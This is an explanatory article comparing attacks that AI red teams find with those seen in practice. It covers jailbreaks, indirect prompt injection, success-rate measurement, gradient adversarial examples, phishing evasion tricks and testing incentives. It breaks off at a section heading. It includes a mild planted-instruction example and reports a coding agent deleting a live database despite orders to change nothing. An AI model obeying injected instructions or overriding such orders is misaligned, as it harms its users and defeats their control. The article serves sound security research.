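# Attacks found by AI red teams and attacks used in practice

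## What red teams look for and what can be seen in real use

An AI red team attacks an AI system, by hand or with software, to find its failures before others do. The targets are mostly large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and agents, which companies build by giving a model tools to read mail, browse the web, run code or spend money. Every major laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it releases a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them, as Kaur observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). How useful these evaluations are depends partly on whether the attacks red teams find resemble the ones that users and criminals try.

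The term "red team" comes from the US military, which by the 1960s was using it for the side that played the Soviet Union in simulations. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) traces the idea centuries further back, to warfare and religion. Computer security borrowed the term for professionals who play the enemy by trying to break into a client's building or network while a "blue team" defends it.

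AI red teaming reached a wide public in August 2023, when the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON. Thousands of people signed up to make eight language models misbehave, for example by giving a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a made-up credit card number. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said afterwards that coaxing a model with prompts is closer to stress testing than to traditional red teaming, and that it leaves out attacks such as stealing the model. A stress test doesn't involve an enemy, so a team that looks for any input that makes the model fail will find some failures that nobody outside the team had a reason to cause.

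Developers get their attacks from hired experts, from crowds and from software. An expert in biology or network security, for example, tests the system within her own field and adjusts her attacks as it responds, which a benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts) does not allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this a key advantage of red teaming, but warns that results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use.

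*Reality Check* (2025) presents public red teaming as a complement to expert work because it widens the range of risks tested. Public contests also produce many attempts. In a contest the company Gray Swan AI reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), drew almost 2,000 people and about 1.8 million attempts.

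The newest source of attacks is software that learns to attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained against a varied population of defender models. The attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack while still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks.

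### The terms, with one example

Take an assistant that reads a person's email and books their train tickets. Its *attack surface* is every point at which someone could make it misbehave: the box the user types in, each incoming email, the railway's web page, the tool that buys tickets, the password to the account. The term is standard in computer security, where NIST's *attack surface* is the set of points on a system's boundary at which an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or take data out. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

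A *threat model* states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, and what access and resources they have. For the ticket assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who wants it to buy an unnecessary seat upgrade, can send it a single email, never sees its replies, and will spend an afternoon on the attack. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red alter one tool result or a few unimportant files and query the target model a limited number of times. They call this attacker realistic, and in some respects it is, but GPT-Red could sometimes also read every step the target took after an attack, which a stranger sending an email normally cannot.

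A *jailbreak* is a prompt that a user writes to make a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a pupil whose tutoring program refuses to write essays might ask it for a scene in which a character reads a finished essay aloud. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the user is the victim. Someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the AI system that reads it obeys them instead of its user. A mild case would be a railway newsletter with a line in white text telling any AI reader to choose a window seat.

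*Attack success rate* can be measured per attempt or per scenario, and both conventions are in use. If testers send the ticket assistant twenty emails in each of ten scenarios, and eight of the 200 emails work, spread over five scenarios, the rate is 4 percent per attempt and 50 percent per scenario. The Gray Swan contest counted attempts, and its rates ran from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wallace and colleagues count an attack on a scenario as successful if at least one attempt succeeds. In the earlier contest, roughly 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, about 3.4 percent, but on a subset of its material the rate came close to 100 percent for most models once an attacker had ten queries per target behaviour.

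Repeated tries alone can produce success rates like that. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that a prompt with a 1 percent chance of success on each try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods to an older open model, Llama 2, without using a jailbreak. With fifty tries each and the randomness of the replies turned up, 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had scored 88 percent, though with a different automated judge.

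*Coverage* is the number of distinct kinds of attack, in a stated classification, that testers have tried or carried out successfully. If the testers list five kinds of attack on the ticket assistant and try only malicious emails, they have covered one of the five, however many emails they wrote. A high success rate can hide low coverage. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes many automated attacks as strong but narrow, because they search for a single class of jailbreak.

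### Three ways for tests and use to disagree

Red teams may find attacks that nobody uses and miss some that are in use. Even when testers and attackers both know of an attack, the testers may misjudge how often it happens or how much harm it does.

Many known attacks seem never to have been used in practice. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of failures involving AI agents and similar systems. Of these, 285 were research demonstrations or flaws found through responsible disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw to the vendor so that it can be fixed. Only 5 of the 285 harmed a real party. The other 202 were attacks observed in the wild or failures with no attacker involved, and 179 of them did harm. One of the demonstrations, from June 2025, was a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data. Nobody has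 documented any customer losses from it.

Some of the 280 harmless records, though, may describe attacks that criminals would have used given the chance. Microsoft patched the Copilot flaw before the researchers made it public, and a flaw patched in time leaves the same record as one that never interested anyone. The registry is also a selection of what people chose to publish, compiled by staff of a company that sells agent security. Kumar and colleagues themselves say that it can't be used to calculate failure rates.

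Attacks that tests miss are harder to illustrate, since a private test may have found them, but one can show where a published test plan leaves them out. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, used ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The most dangerous operator in the set, which ran a spying campaign against governments and critical infrastructure, used about as many techniques as each of dozens of moderately dangerous ones. It differed from them because an AI agent chained the steps together and chose many of them itself, and the catalogue has no entry for that. A red team working down the catalogue would have tested the individual steps but might not have tested an agent's ability to combine them.

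Agents also fail in ways that no attack would reveal. Kumar and colleagues compared InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 test cases for agents, with their registry. The test cases cover three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces, and each case begins with an instruction planted by an attacker. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of them harmful. In one harmful case, the coding agent at the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

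The banned accounts show that frequency can be a poor guide to harm. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used the model to write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network, but those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole set. Anthropic devised the score and based it partly on its own classifiers, so the size of the gap deserves some caution. Still, a red team that divided its time according to frequency would spend very little on lateral movement.

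### Can it break, and how often will it fail?

How much these disagreements matter depends on what the test was for. Some tests are meant to find out whether anyone can break the system at all, and others to estimate how often it will fail in use. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar distinction between red teaming as an "existence proof" and red teaming as measurement.

A red team needs only one reproducible success to prove that an attack is possible. It makes no difference whether anyone has tried the attack outside the laboratory, and how often it is used hardly matters. If a red team reports an attack that nobody uses, the worst consequence is that the developer fixes problems in the wrong order. Missing an attack is more serious, because the claim "we could not break it" then turns out to have been false.

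A red team's overall success rate depends on the mix of attacks it tests. Suppose 50 percent of elaborate attacks on a system succeed, but only 1 percent of crude ones do. A test made up of 90 percent elaborate attacks will report a success rate of about 45 percent. If 99 percent of real attacks are crude, the rate in use will be about 1.5 percent. The test overstates the rate by a factor of thirty, even though each individual result is correct. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore include the mix in the threat model, which they define as a criterion for success, the conditions under which the attacker works, and a probability distribution over the attacker's goals. That distribution has to be based on real use if the test is meant to predict failures in use.

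Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company, has calculated how much evidence a clean test provides when it has the right mix of prompts. If a system fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails once in a hundred prompts would pass all 520 about 0.5 percent of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against failures that common. A model that fails once in a thousand would pass them all 59 percent of the time, and pushing that figure below 5 percent takes about 3,000 prompts. The prompts must also be independent, so a hundred probes from an expert count as one trial if each is shaped by the last reply.

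When a test has the wrong mix of prompts, adding more prompts in the same mix does not help. The failures may be concentrated in kinds of prompts that users send often but the test barely includes, so finding zero failures in the test sets no upper limit on failures in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. A difference is expected, because the benchmarks contain attacks and the collection records ordinary use. A comparison with real attack traffic would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of it.

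### Why real attacks are hard to see

*Detection bias* means that a record tends to reflect what someone was able and willing to notice more than what happened. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, which must also fit its definitions. The losses compound, so if half of all cases got through each of these six stages, fewer than 2 in 100 would enter the database.

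The incidents that get into databases are not a fair sample. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American teenager gets in easily, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably does not. The totals also depend on who collects them. At the time of writing, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in one well-known database and 9,218 in another. A rising count could mean that AI systems do more harm per use, that more people use them, or that more people report incidents.

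*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) points out that security incidents can stay hidden because a vendor may fix a flaw quietly, or nobody may notice the attacker. Which incidents become public depends heavily on who chooses to publish. One research site was the leading source for 75 of the 336 registry records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Without the ten largest sources, the share of records with real harm rises from 24 to 40 percent.

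The companies that run the models are better placed than any outsider to see attacks in real use, because the conversations pass through their machines. But they mostly see what their detectors flag, and they keep the logs private. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, notes that companies that invest more in detection also find more violations. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts, which they picked because enough was known about them to classify. The share with at least medium risk rose from 33 to 56 percent between the two halves of their study year, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

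Public reports describe only a small part of the misuse that occurs. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) puts the number of accounts banned in the second half of 2025, for violations of all kinds, at 1.45 million. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the most notable and novel cases the company has identified, which it says "aren't typical misuse".

Competent attackers also try to hide their activity. In one case that Anthropic describes, extortionists stole a company's keys to an AI service and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear under the name of the key's owner.

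Developers build their detectors largely from attacks they already know about, and some of that knowledge comes from their own red teams. An attack that a red team has described is therefore more likely to show up in the provider's logs than an equally common one that nobody has described. As a result, comparing red-team findings with logged attacks will probably show more agreement than really exists, which makes the red teams' tests look better than they are.

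## Why tests and real attacks can be expected to differ

Even a complete record of real attacks would probably not match what red teams find, because testers and attackers have different goals and budgets, and often different targets. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the older field that studies how to fool spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers, have argued about this mismatch for years. Much of their argument also applies to language models.

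### Incentives, costs and targets

Automated attackers usually earn a reward each time an attack succeeds, so they increasingly repeat the kinds of attack that have already worked. They try other kinds less and less, although some of those might have worked with a little more effort. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) lists several cases of this narrowing in research on prompt injection. PIMiner has seven strategies, but two of them supply about 80 percent of the examples it works from. RL-Hammer tends to settle on one pattern. OpenAI's GPT-Red converged on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

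Human testers also adjust their attacks to the scoring rules. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The contest ranked teams by how many detectors they evaded and how few queries they sent. The winning team had planned to build a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the plan when it saw that the leader had used only a few hundred. A criminal with no ranking to consider might have gone ahead. Criminals also repeat what works, but for them an attack works if it brings in more than it costs.

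A tester with permission can fail a thousand times and lose only time and computing power, but each time a real attacker fails, the target may notice and block the account. Testers often know more, too. The AutoPI attacker gets the user's current task in every scenario and reads a transcript after every attempt. Damianakis and Psounis call this setting "deliberately permissive" and say that their numbers don't estimate the risk in real use or put a limit on what other attackers could do. Real attackers do have some advantages over testers. They can work for months, use stolen accounts, aim at thousands of victims at once and keep going when somebody gets hurt.

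An attacker also has little reason to use a clever method when a crude one will do. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a 2022 exchange in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without obvious marks in common, not computing an input to fool a model. He also asked why a defender should prioritize such attacks when plenty of more common ones already got through.

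Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) came to a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* after examining deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. They judged unsophisticated attacks more probable than sophisticated ones and just as hard to stop. For example, someone who can send images straight to a cloud vision service can swap one picture for another. Fooling a camera would require projecting a fake object into the scene or printing a patch designed with detailed knowledge of the model. The patch is a better subject for a research paper because swapping pictures needs no study.

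Tests often examine a model without the product around it. Evtimov and colleagues traced many of the flaws they found to ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. A test of any one model would have missed those flaws, and improving each model would not have fixed them.

The rest of the product can also stop an attack that works on the model alone. Facebook's defence against spam, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of normal users, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, and the image and text classifiers that researchers often attack are mostly used there. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it, which makes it hard to improve the attack by trial and error. A laboratory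 test that lets the attacker query the content classifier freely leaves out the other three layers.

### The dispute over gradients

In machine learning, a gradient measures how much a model's error would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker who knows the gradient can calculate which small changes will do the most damage. The simplest attack of this kind turns an input x into

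x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

where J is the model's error on x and ∇J is its gradient. Each number in the input moves by a small amount ε in whichever direction increases the error. The result is an *adversarial example*, which may look unchanged to a person but which the model gets wrong. To calculate the gradient exactly, the attacker needs the model's internal parameters, and few outsiders have them.

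Thousands of papers have studied such attacks, and by 2018 researchers disagreed about the purpose of this work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) got around seven of nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. It argued that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. A few months later, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues complained in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern.

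According to slides for a later talk by Apruzzese and colleagues (2023), a research seminar in July 2022 opened with a survey in which people who build AI systems responded to the idea of defending against such attacks with "Why do so?" Several participants from industry then remarked that "real attackers guess", which became the slogan of the dispute. Apruzzese and colleagues set out to check whether the remark was true.

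The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. They then turned to a security company whose phishing detector uses several image classifiers to recognise logos and login forms. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of web pages. Among pages aimed at the 40 most targeted domains, there were 9,174 that it could not confidently classify and sent to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might have been adversarial examples. The pages they discarded were merely unlike anything in the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

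The attackers used simple tricks on the 100 pages, sometimes more than one per page. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

This is good evidence that simple tricks can confuse a commercial detector and that criminals use them, but weaker evidence that criminals never compute gradients. The researchers saw only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A highly successful adversarial example would have made the detector confident and wrong, so the page would never have reached an analyst. A finished page also doesn't show how someone made it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that only the attacker could settle the matter,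 and on one of their last slides they write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

A phishing page has to fool a person as well as the detector. If it evades the detector but looks wrong to the victim, the criminal earns nothing, and a test against the detector alone would miss this. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) therefore showed users pages from the same set of 100 alongside pages altered in a laboratory.

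The phishing contest shows that the choice of best attack can depend on whether effort is measured in queries or labour. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers commonly judge attacks by the number of queries, and by that measure the winning team, with 320, did best. But the winners were two people who finished on day 42, the last day, although they spent some of that time waiting to see what their rivals did. The team that sent 608 queries was one person, who finished on day 12. The team that sent 9,982 had probably automated the work and may have put in little effort. A criminal whose main expense is labour might well prefer the method of either of these two teams to that of the winners.

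Research papers rarely cover these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20 percent included experiments on real systems, 27 percent did not mention economics, and three papers gave a cost in money.

Even an attacker willing to pay may not have the access that researchers assume. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could see or change in their systems. Each of the six types of attack considered was possible against some of these systems, but research papers often assumed conditions too favourable to the attacker. Only 4.1 percent of respondents let outsiders both inspect the model and send it inputs, which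 the standard gradient attack requires. Attacks that use only inputs and outputs were possible against the systems of 34.6 percent.

Researchers also mostly studied query limits that were rare in practice. Of the eleven attacks of this second kind that Grosse and colleagues compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 percent of respondents reported a limit in that range. Over a third allowed outsiders no queries, about 16 percent allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit.

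These answers cover only the access that respondents knew about, so the true exposure may be greater, as Grosse and colleagues point out. The survey dates from the spring and summer of 2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Anyone can type into a public chatbot and read its replies, so the argument that attackers can't reach the model is much weaker for chatbots than for a fraud detector inside a bank. The argument that attackers prefer low-effort methods applies to both.

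Later work mostly accepts that an attacker with access to a model's gradients is unrealistic, but still uses one in tests. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) extends the criticism to software that detects network intrusions, especially when its models keep changing. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) agree that outsiders can hardly ever obtain gradients from such a system, because they can't even send it queries. They still ran gradient attacks on about 2,200 configurations, reasoning that a design that survives an attacker this strong should also survive a weaker one.

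That reasoning holds as long as the weaker attacker uses the same kind of attack. A detector may withstand tiny calculated changes and still fail against a crude trick that the test did not include. Evtimov and colleagues had already warned that the known defences offered no guarantee against the attacks most likely in practice. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also considered an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best ones.

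### Averages and worst cases

Both sides of this dispute can be right about the same system, as a small example shows. Suppose that attacks on a system fall into three classes. Class A succeeds 90 percent of the time, class B 40 percent and class C 5 percent. A red team divides its attempts 80/15/5 among A, B and C, while real attackers divide theirs 2/18/80. The overall success rates are then:

- in the test, 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 78.25 percent
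- in real use, 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 13 percent

The developer has time to fix one class completely. The table gives the success rates after each possible fix. Its last column assumes that all attackers switch to whatever works best.

| Class fixed | Success in the test | Success with today's attackers | Success if attackers switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.25% | 13% | 90% |
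| A | 6.25% | 11.2% | 40% |
| B | 72.25% | 5.8% | 90% |
| C | 78% | 9% | 90% |

A developer who relies on the test will fix A and report that the success rate has fallen by more than 90 percent. But today's attackers rarely use A, so their success rate falls only from 13 to 11.2 percent. The test overstated the danger by a factor of six before the fix and understates it afterwards. Out of every 100 attacks today, fixing B would prevent 7.2 successes, fixing C 4 and fixing A only 1.8.

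If attackers switch to A, the order of priority changes. Fixing B or C then achieves nothing, because everyone can use A. Fixing A forces attackers back to B, which succeeds 40 percent of the time. That lowers the success rate by fifty points, compared with less than two points against today's attackers.

Damianakis and Psounis express the worst-case view as an inequality. Let R(c) be the share of attacks that a system survives when an attacker limited to class c tries as hard as possible. Then

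min R(c) over the tested classes ≥ min R(c) over all classes

The tested classes are a subset of all attack classes, so the minimum over all classes can only be equal to or lower than the minimum over the tested ones. Once the developer has fixed A, for instance, the system survives 100 percent of attacks in class A, 60 percent in B and 95 percent in C. A red team that tests only A and C will report a worst case of 95 percent, when the true figure is 60. The two minimums are equal only if the tested classes include one with the lowest survival rate of all. Leaving out classes can therefore only make the worst case look better than it is, whereas testing the wrong mix of classes can push an average in either direction.

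The inequality also assumes that the attacker finds the best attack within each class, which real tests don't guarantee. Damianakis and Psounis cite a result in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 percent of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36 percent when the attacker was restricted to a single technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, so its search evidently stopped well short of the best attack.

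An average is the right measure when attacks are numerous, each does limited harm and attackers change their methods slowly. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use averages to work out when a company should pay for a model that resists attack. Such models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy a, a fraction p of all inputs are attacks, and the robust model's accuracy is lower by z. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even when

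z = p × a

If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and attacks make up 1 percent of inputs, a robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which means staying above 94.05 percent. That is before counting the extra cost of training it. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model can lose up to about 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the difference in cost can be far larger, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad, but they still advise most companies against building robust models.

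The weak point of their calculation is that it treats p as fixed. If a bank leaves a vulnerability unfixed because only 1 percent of applications exploit it, that share may rise once more people learn about it.

The worst case is the better guide when a single success would be intolerable, or when attackers can easily find and copy the best method. A company can tolerate a spam filter that misses one message in a hundred, but not an assistant that hands the whole payroll to one stranger in a hundred. Many systems fall in between, because attackers do switch to better methods, but only after some delay and effort.

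### Is an unused attack unimportant?

Ordinary software offers the best statistics on how many known weaknesses attackers use. Researchers and companies record software flaws in a public list, where each gets a CVE number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck says that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of flaws and that this share has remained stable. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the share was about 1 percent in July for flaws that AI discovered.

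Attackers ignore nearly all flaws. No security team can repair everything at once, so there is a good case for starting with the flaws that attackers use. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, makes this case, arguing that severity scores alone are not enough to set priorities.

Even if the share of published flaws that are exploited is 1.4 percent in both years, the number exploited roughly doubles, from about 670 to about 1,400. The share is also unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, shows both counts with a warning against dividing one by the other. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the published count without any change in what attackers do. Attackers have also had less time to exploit recent flaws.

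A finding that attackers have not used a flaw can quickly go out of date, as events at the end of 2026 showed. OpenEMR is a free program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use to keep patient records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on decoy servers that VulnCheck set up with vulnerable versions of the program. Attackers began using five flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers on 8 November. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, which used eight flaws in all, six of them new. Attackers did not use most of the more than 100 OpenEMR flaws that became public that month, which fits the general statistics. But none of the eight they did use appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, so anyone relying on it would have thought they were unused.

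The 1.4 percent can't serve as an estimate of what share of red-team findings criminals will use, because the CVE list covers a huge range of products, including many that few attackers care about, whereas red teams often work on a handful of models with millions of users. But attackers ignore most weaknesses because they gain too little from exploiting them, and that reason also applies to red-team findings.

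The three classes of attack from the earlier example show how that can change. Suppose a success is worth $20 to the attacker, and one attempt costs $30 in class A, which needs an expert, $8 in class B and 10 cents in class C. The expected profit per attempt, which is the chance of success times $20 minus the cost, is a loss of $12 for A, zero for B and a gain of 90 cents for C, so attackers choose C even though it nearly always fails. If somebody then publishes a tool that cuts the cost of A to $1, its expected profit rises to $17, and an attack that nobody used becomes the most profitable one, although the system hasn't changed. The same happens if the target becomes more valuable. If the developer connects the system to accounts worth $1,000 each, A has an expected profit of $870 per attempt even at its original cost.

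It is harder to tell from published code whether AI is already lowering these costs. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, equal to 87 percent of the 2025 total. AI is adding to the volume, but fakes are common, and reviewers most often reject an entry because it contains no exploit code. In July, a VulnCheck researcher told Poireault that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than exploit them. However, an attacker needs only one working exploit, and once it is public, others can use it without paying for the expert time that had made the attack too expensive.

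## How organisations decide what to test

No organisation can test every attack that might one day be worth an attacker's money, so it has to choose which ones to test. The choice usually starts from a policy on what counts as harm. Laws, deadlines, budgets and the testers' skills and tools narrow the choice further, and what remains goes into the testers' instructions.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and listed its subcategories. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some reports left out the instructions, sometimes because publishing them might help attackers, so readers cannot tell what the testers were asked to look for.

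Feffer and colleagues also measured how much the instructions affect the results. They took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy), each at three levels of detail. The same model then used the 45 versions to write 22,500 attacks on five target models. Naming a different kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching to a different target model, which changed them by a factor of about 1.31.

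More detailed instructions did not reliably produce more successful attacks. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when the instructions covered physical harm in general, but only 5.3 percent when they named a specific poison. A team that asked only about the poison would have underestimated how often the model gives dangerous help. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples (21.7 against 14.4 percent), but the exercises with examples also differed in other parts of their instructions. All the attackers were AI models, and people might respond differently to the same wording. The main conclusion, that an exercise can't rule out harms nobody told the testers to look for, depends little on the exact numbers.

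### Pressure inside companies

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who carry out red teaming or work closely with those who do. The interviewees included company employees, outsourced testers, engineers who tested alongside their main job, and university researchers. More than half had done the work for less than a year.

For some organisations, the law had largely settled what to test. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms that government agencies and internet-monitoring firms had compiled. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a keyword list and discussed nothing beyond it. Such lists make compliance easy to check, but a chatbot can give seriously harmful advice without using any listed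 term. An engineer at an e-commerce company said regulators were unlikely to single out her company, so it aimed to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety.

Leading AI developers also publish their own commitments in frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models. These frameworks address "high-severity or extreme risks", according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers. A test plan written to meet such a commitment will concentrate on catastrophic attacks and may leave out common fraud.

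Deadlines matter because testing often starts late. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said testing began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a flaw in the basic design is expensive to fix, and managers may not want to hear about it. One team testing weather software got into the system behind it and paused the sensors that fed the AI. Its managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Another tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the defenders should win. He had also worked on a government project in which six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

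One manager told testers to use their imagination and avoid known strategies, because the engineers would already have fixed anything documented online. This steered testing away from what attackers do, which is often to use documented methods because somebody else has done the work. A red team could check early on whether the engineers have actually protected the system against those methods.

Few testers drew on research about users. When asked whom they were protecting, the testers gave vague answers. One said "only consumers", meaning customers of her company's shopping platform. Most also did not rely on automated tools. Eleven of the fifteen had high hopes for them but found existing ones inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

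Ren and colleagues interviewed only people who worked in China, and recruited some of them through other interviewees. The interviews show that these pressures exist, but not how common they are elsewhere. University researchers said they had more freedom to choose their methods and report findings to regulators.

### Borrowed definitions of harm

Academic freedom does not guarantee a wide scope, however. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who had built or reused sets of prompts for attacking language models. The researchers found candidates through public collections of datasets and papers, starting with those whose work had the most downloads, citations and similar marks of attention. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry accepted, so the study provides much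 more evidence about universities than about companies.

Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages, though several of them knew that a model may refuse a harmful request at first and comply later in the conversation. None had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming, although one pointed out that it takes a professional to tell whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate.

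Ten of the interviewees reused existing datasets and so adopted the definitions of harm used to build them. One took his prompts from AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Kaur compared with real queries. He chose mostly requests for illegal advice because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another found that the more than 100 labelled harmful actions in BeaverTails were mostly rewordings of the same few. A report that counted those labels as separate kinds of attack would exaggerate its coverage.

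People who built their own datasets also made personal choices. One team collected examples of social stigma and kept those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, raises the questions of who defines problematic behaviour and whose interests the testing protects. The team that collected the stigma examples decided both, and it would probably have excluded a stigma that matters mainly in another country.

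Practical obstacles further limited what researchers could test. OpenAI cut off one laboratory's access to its models after flagging the harmful prompts the study required. Another interviewee had run a contest with more than two million interactions, too many for people to read. Researchers in this position use a language model to judge which attacks succeeded, so their findings depend partly on what the model counts as harmful.

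Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that this way of working overlooks the setting in which people use a model, the course of a longer conversation and the needs of particular users. Their sample excluded work on images, code generation and security exploits, so their criticism applies to red teaming with text. It also concerns public datasets, but a company may test for these things privately.

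### Microsoft's advice to start from the impact

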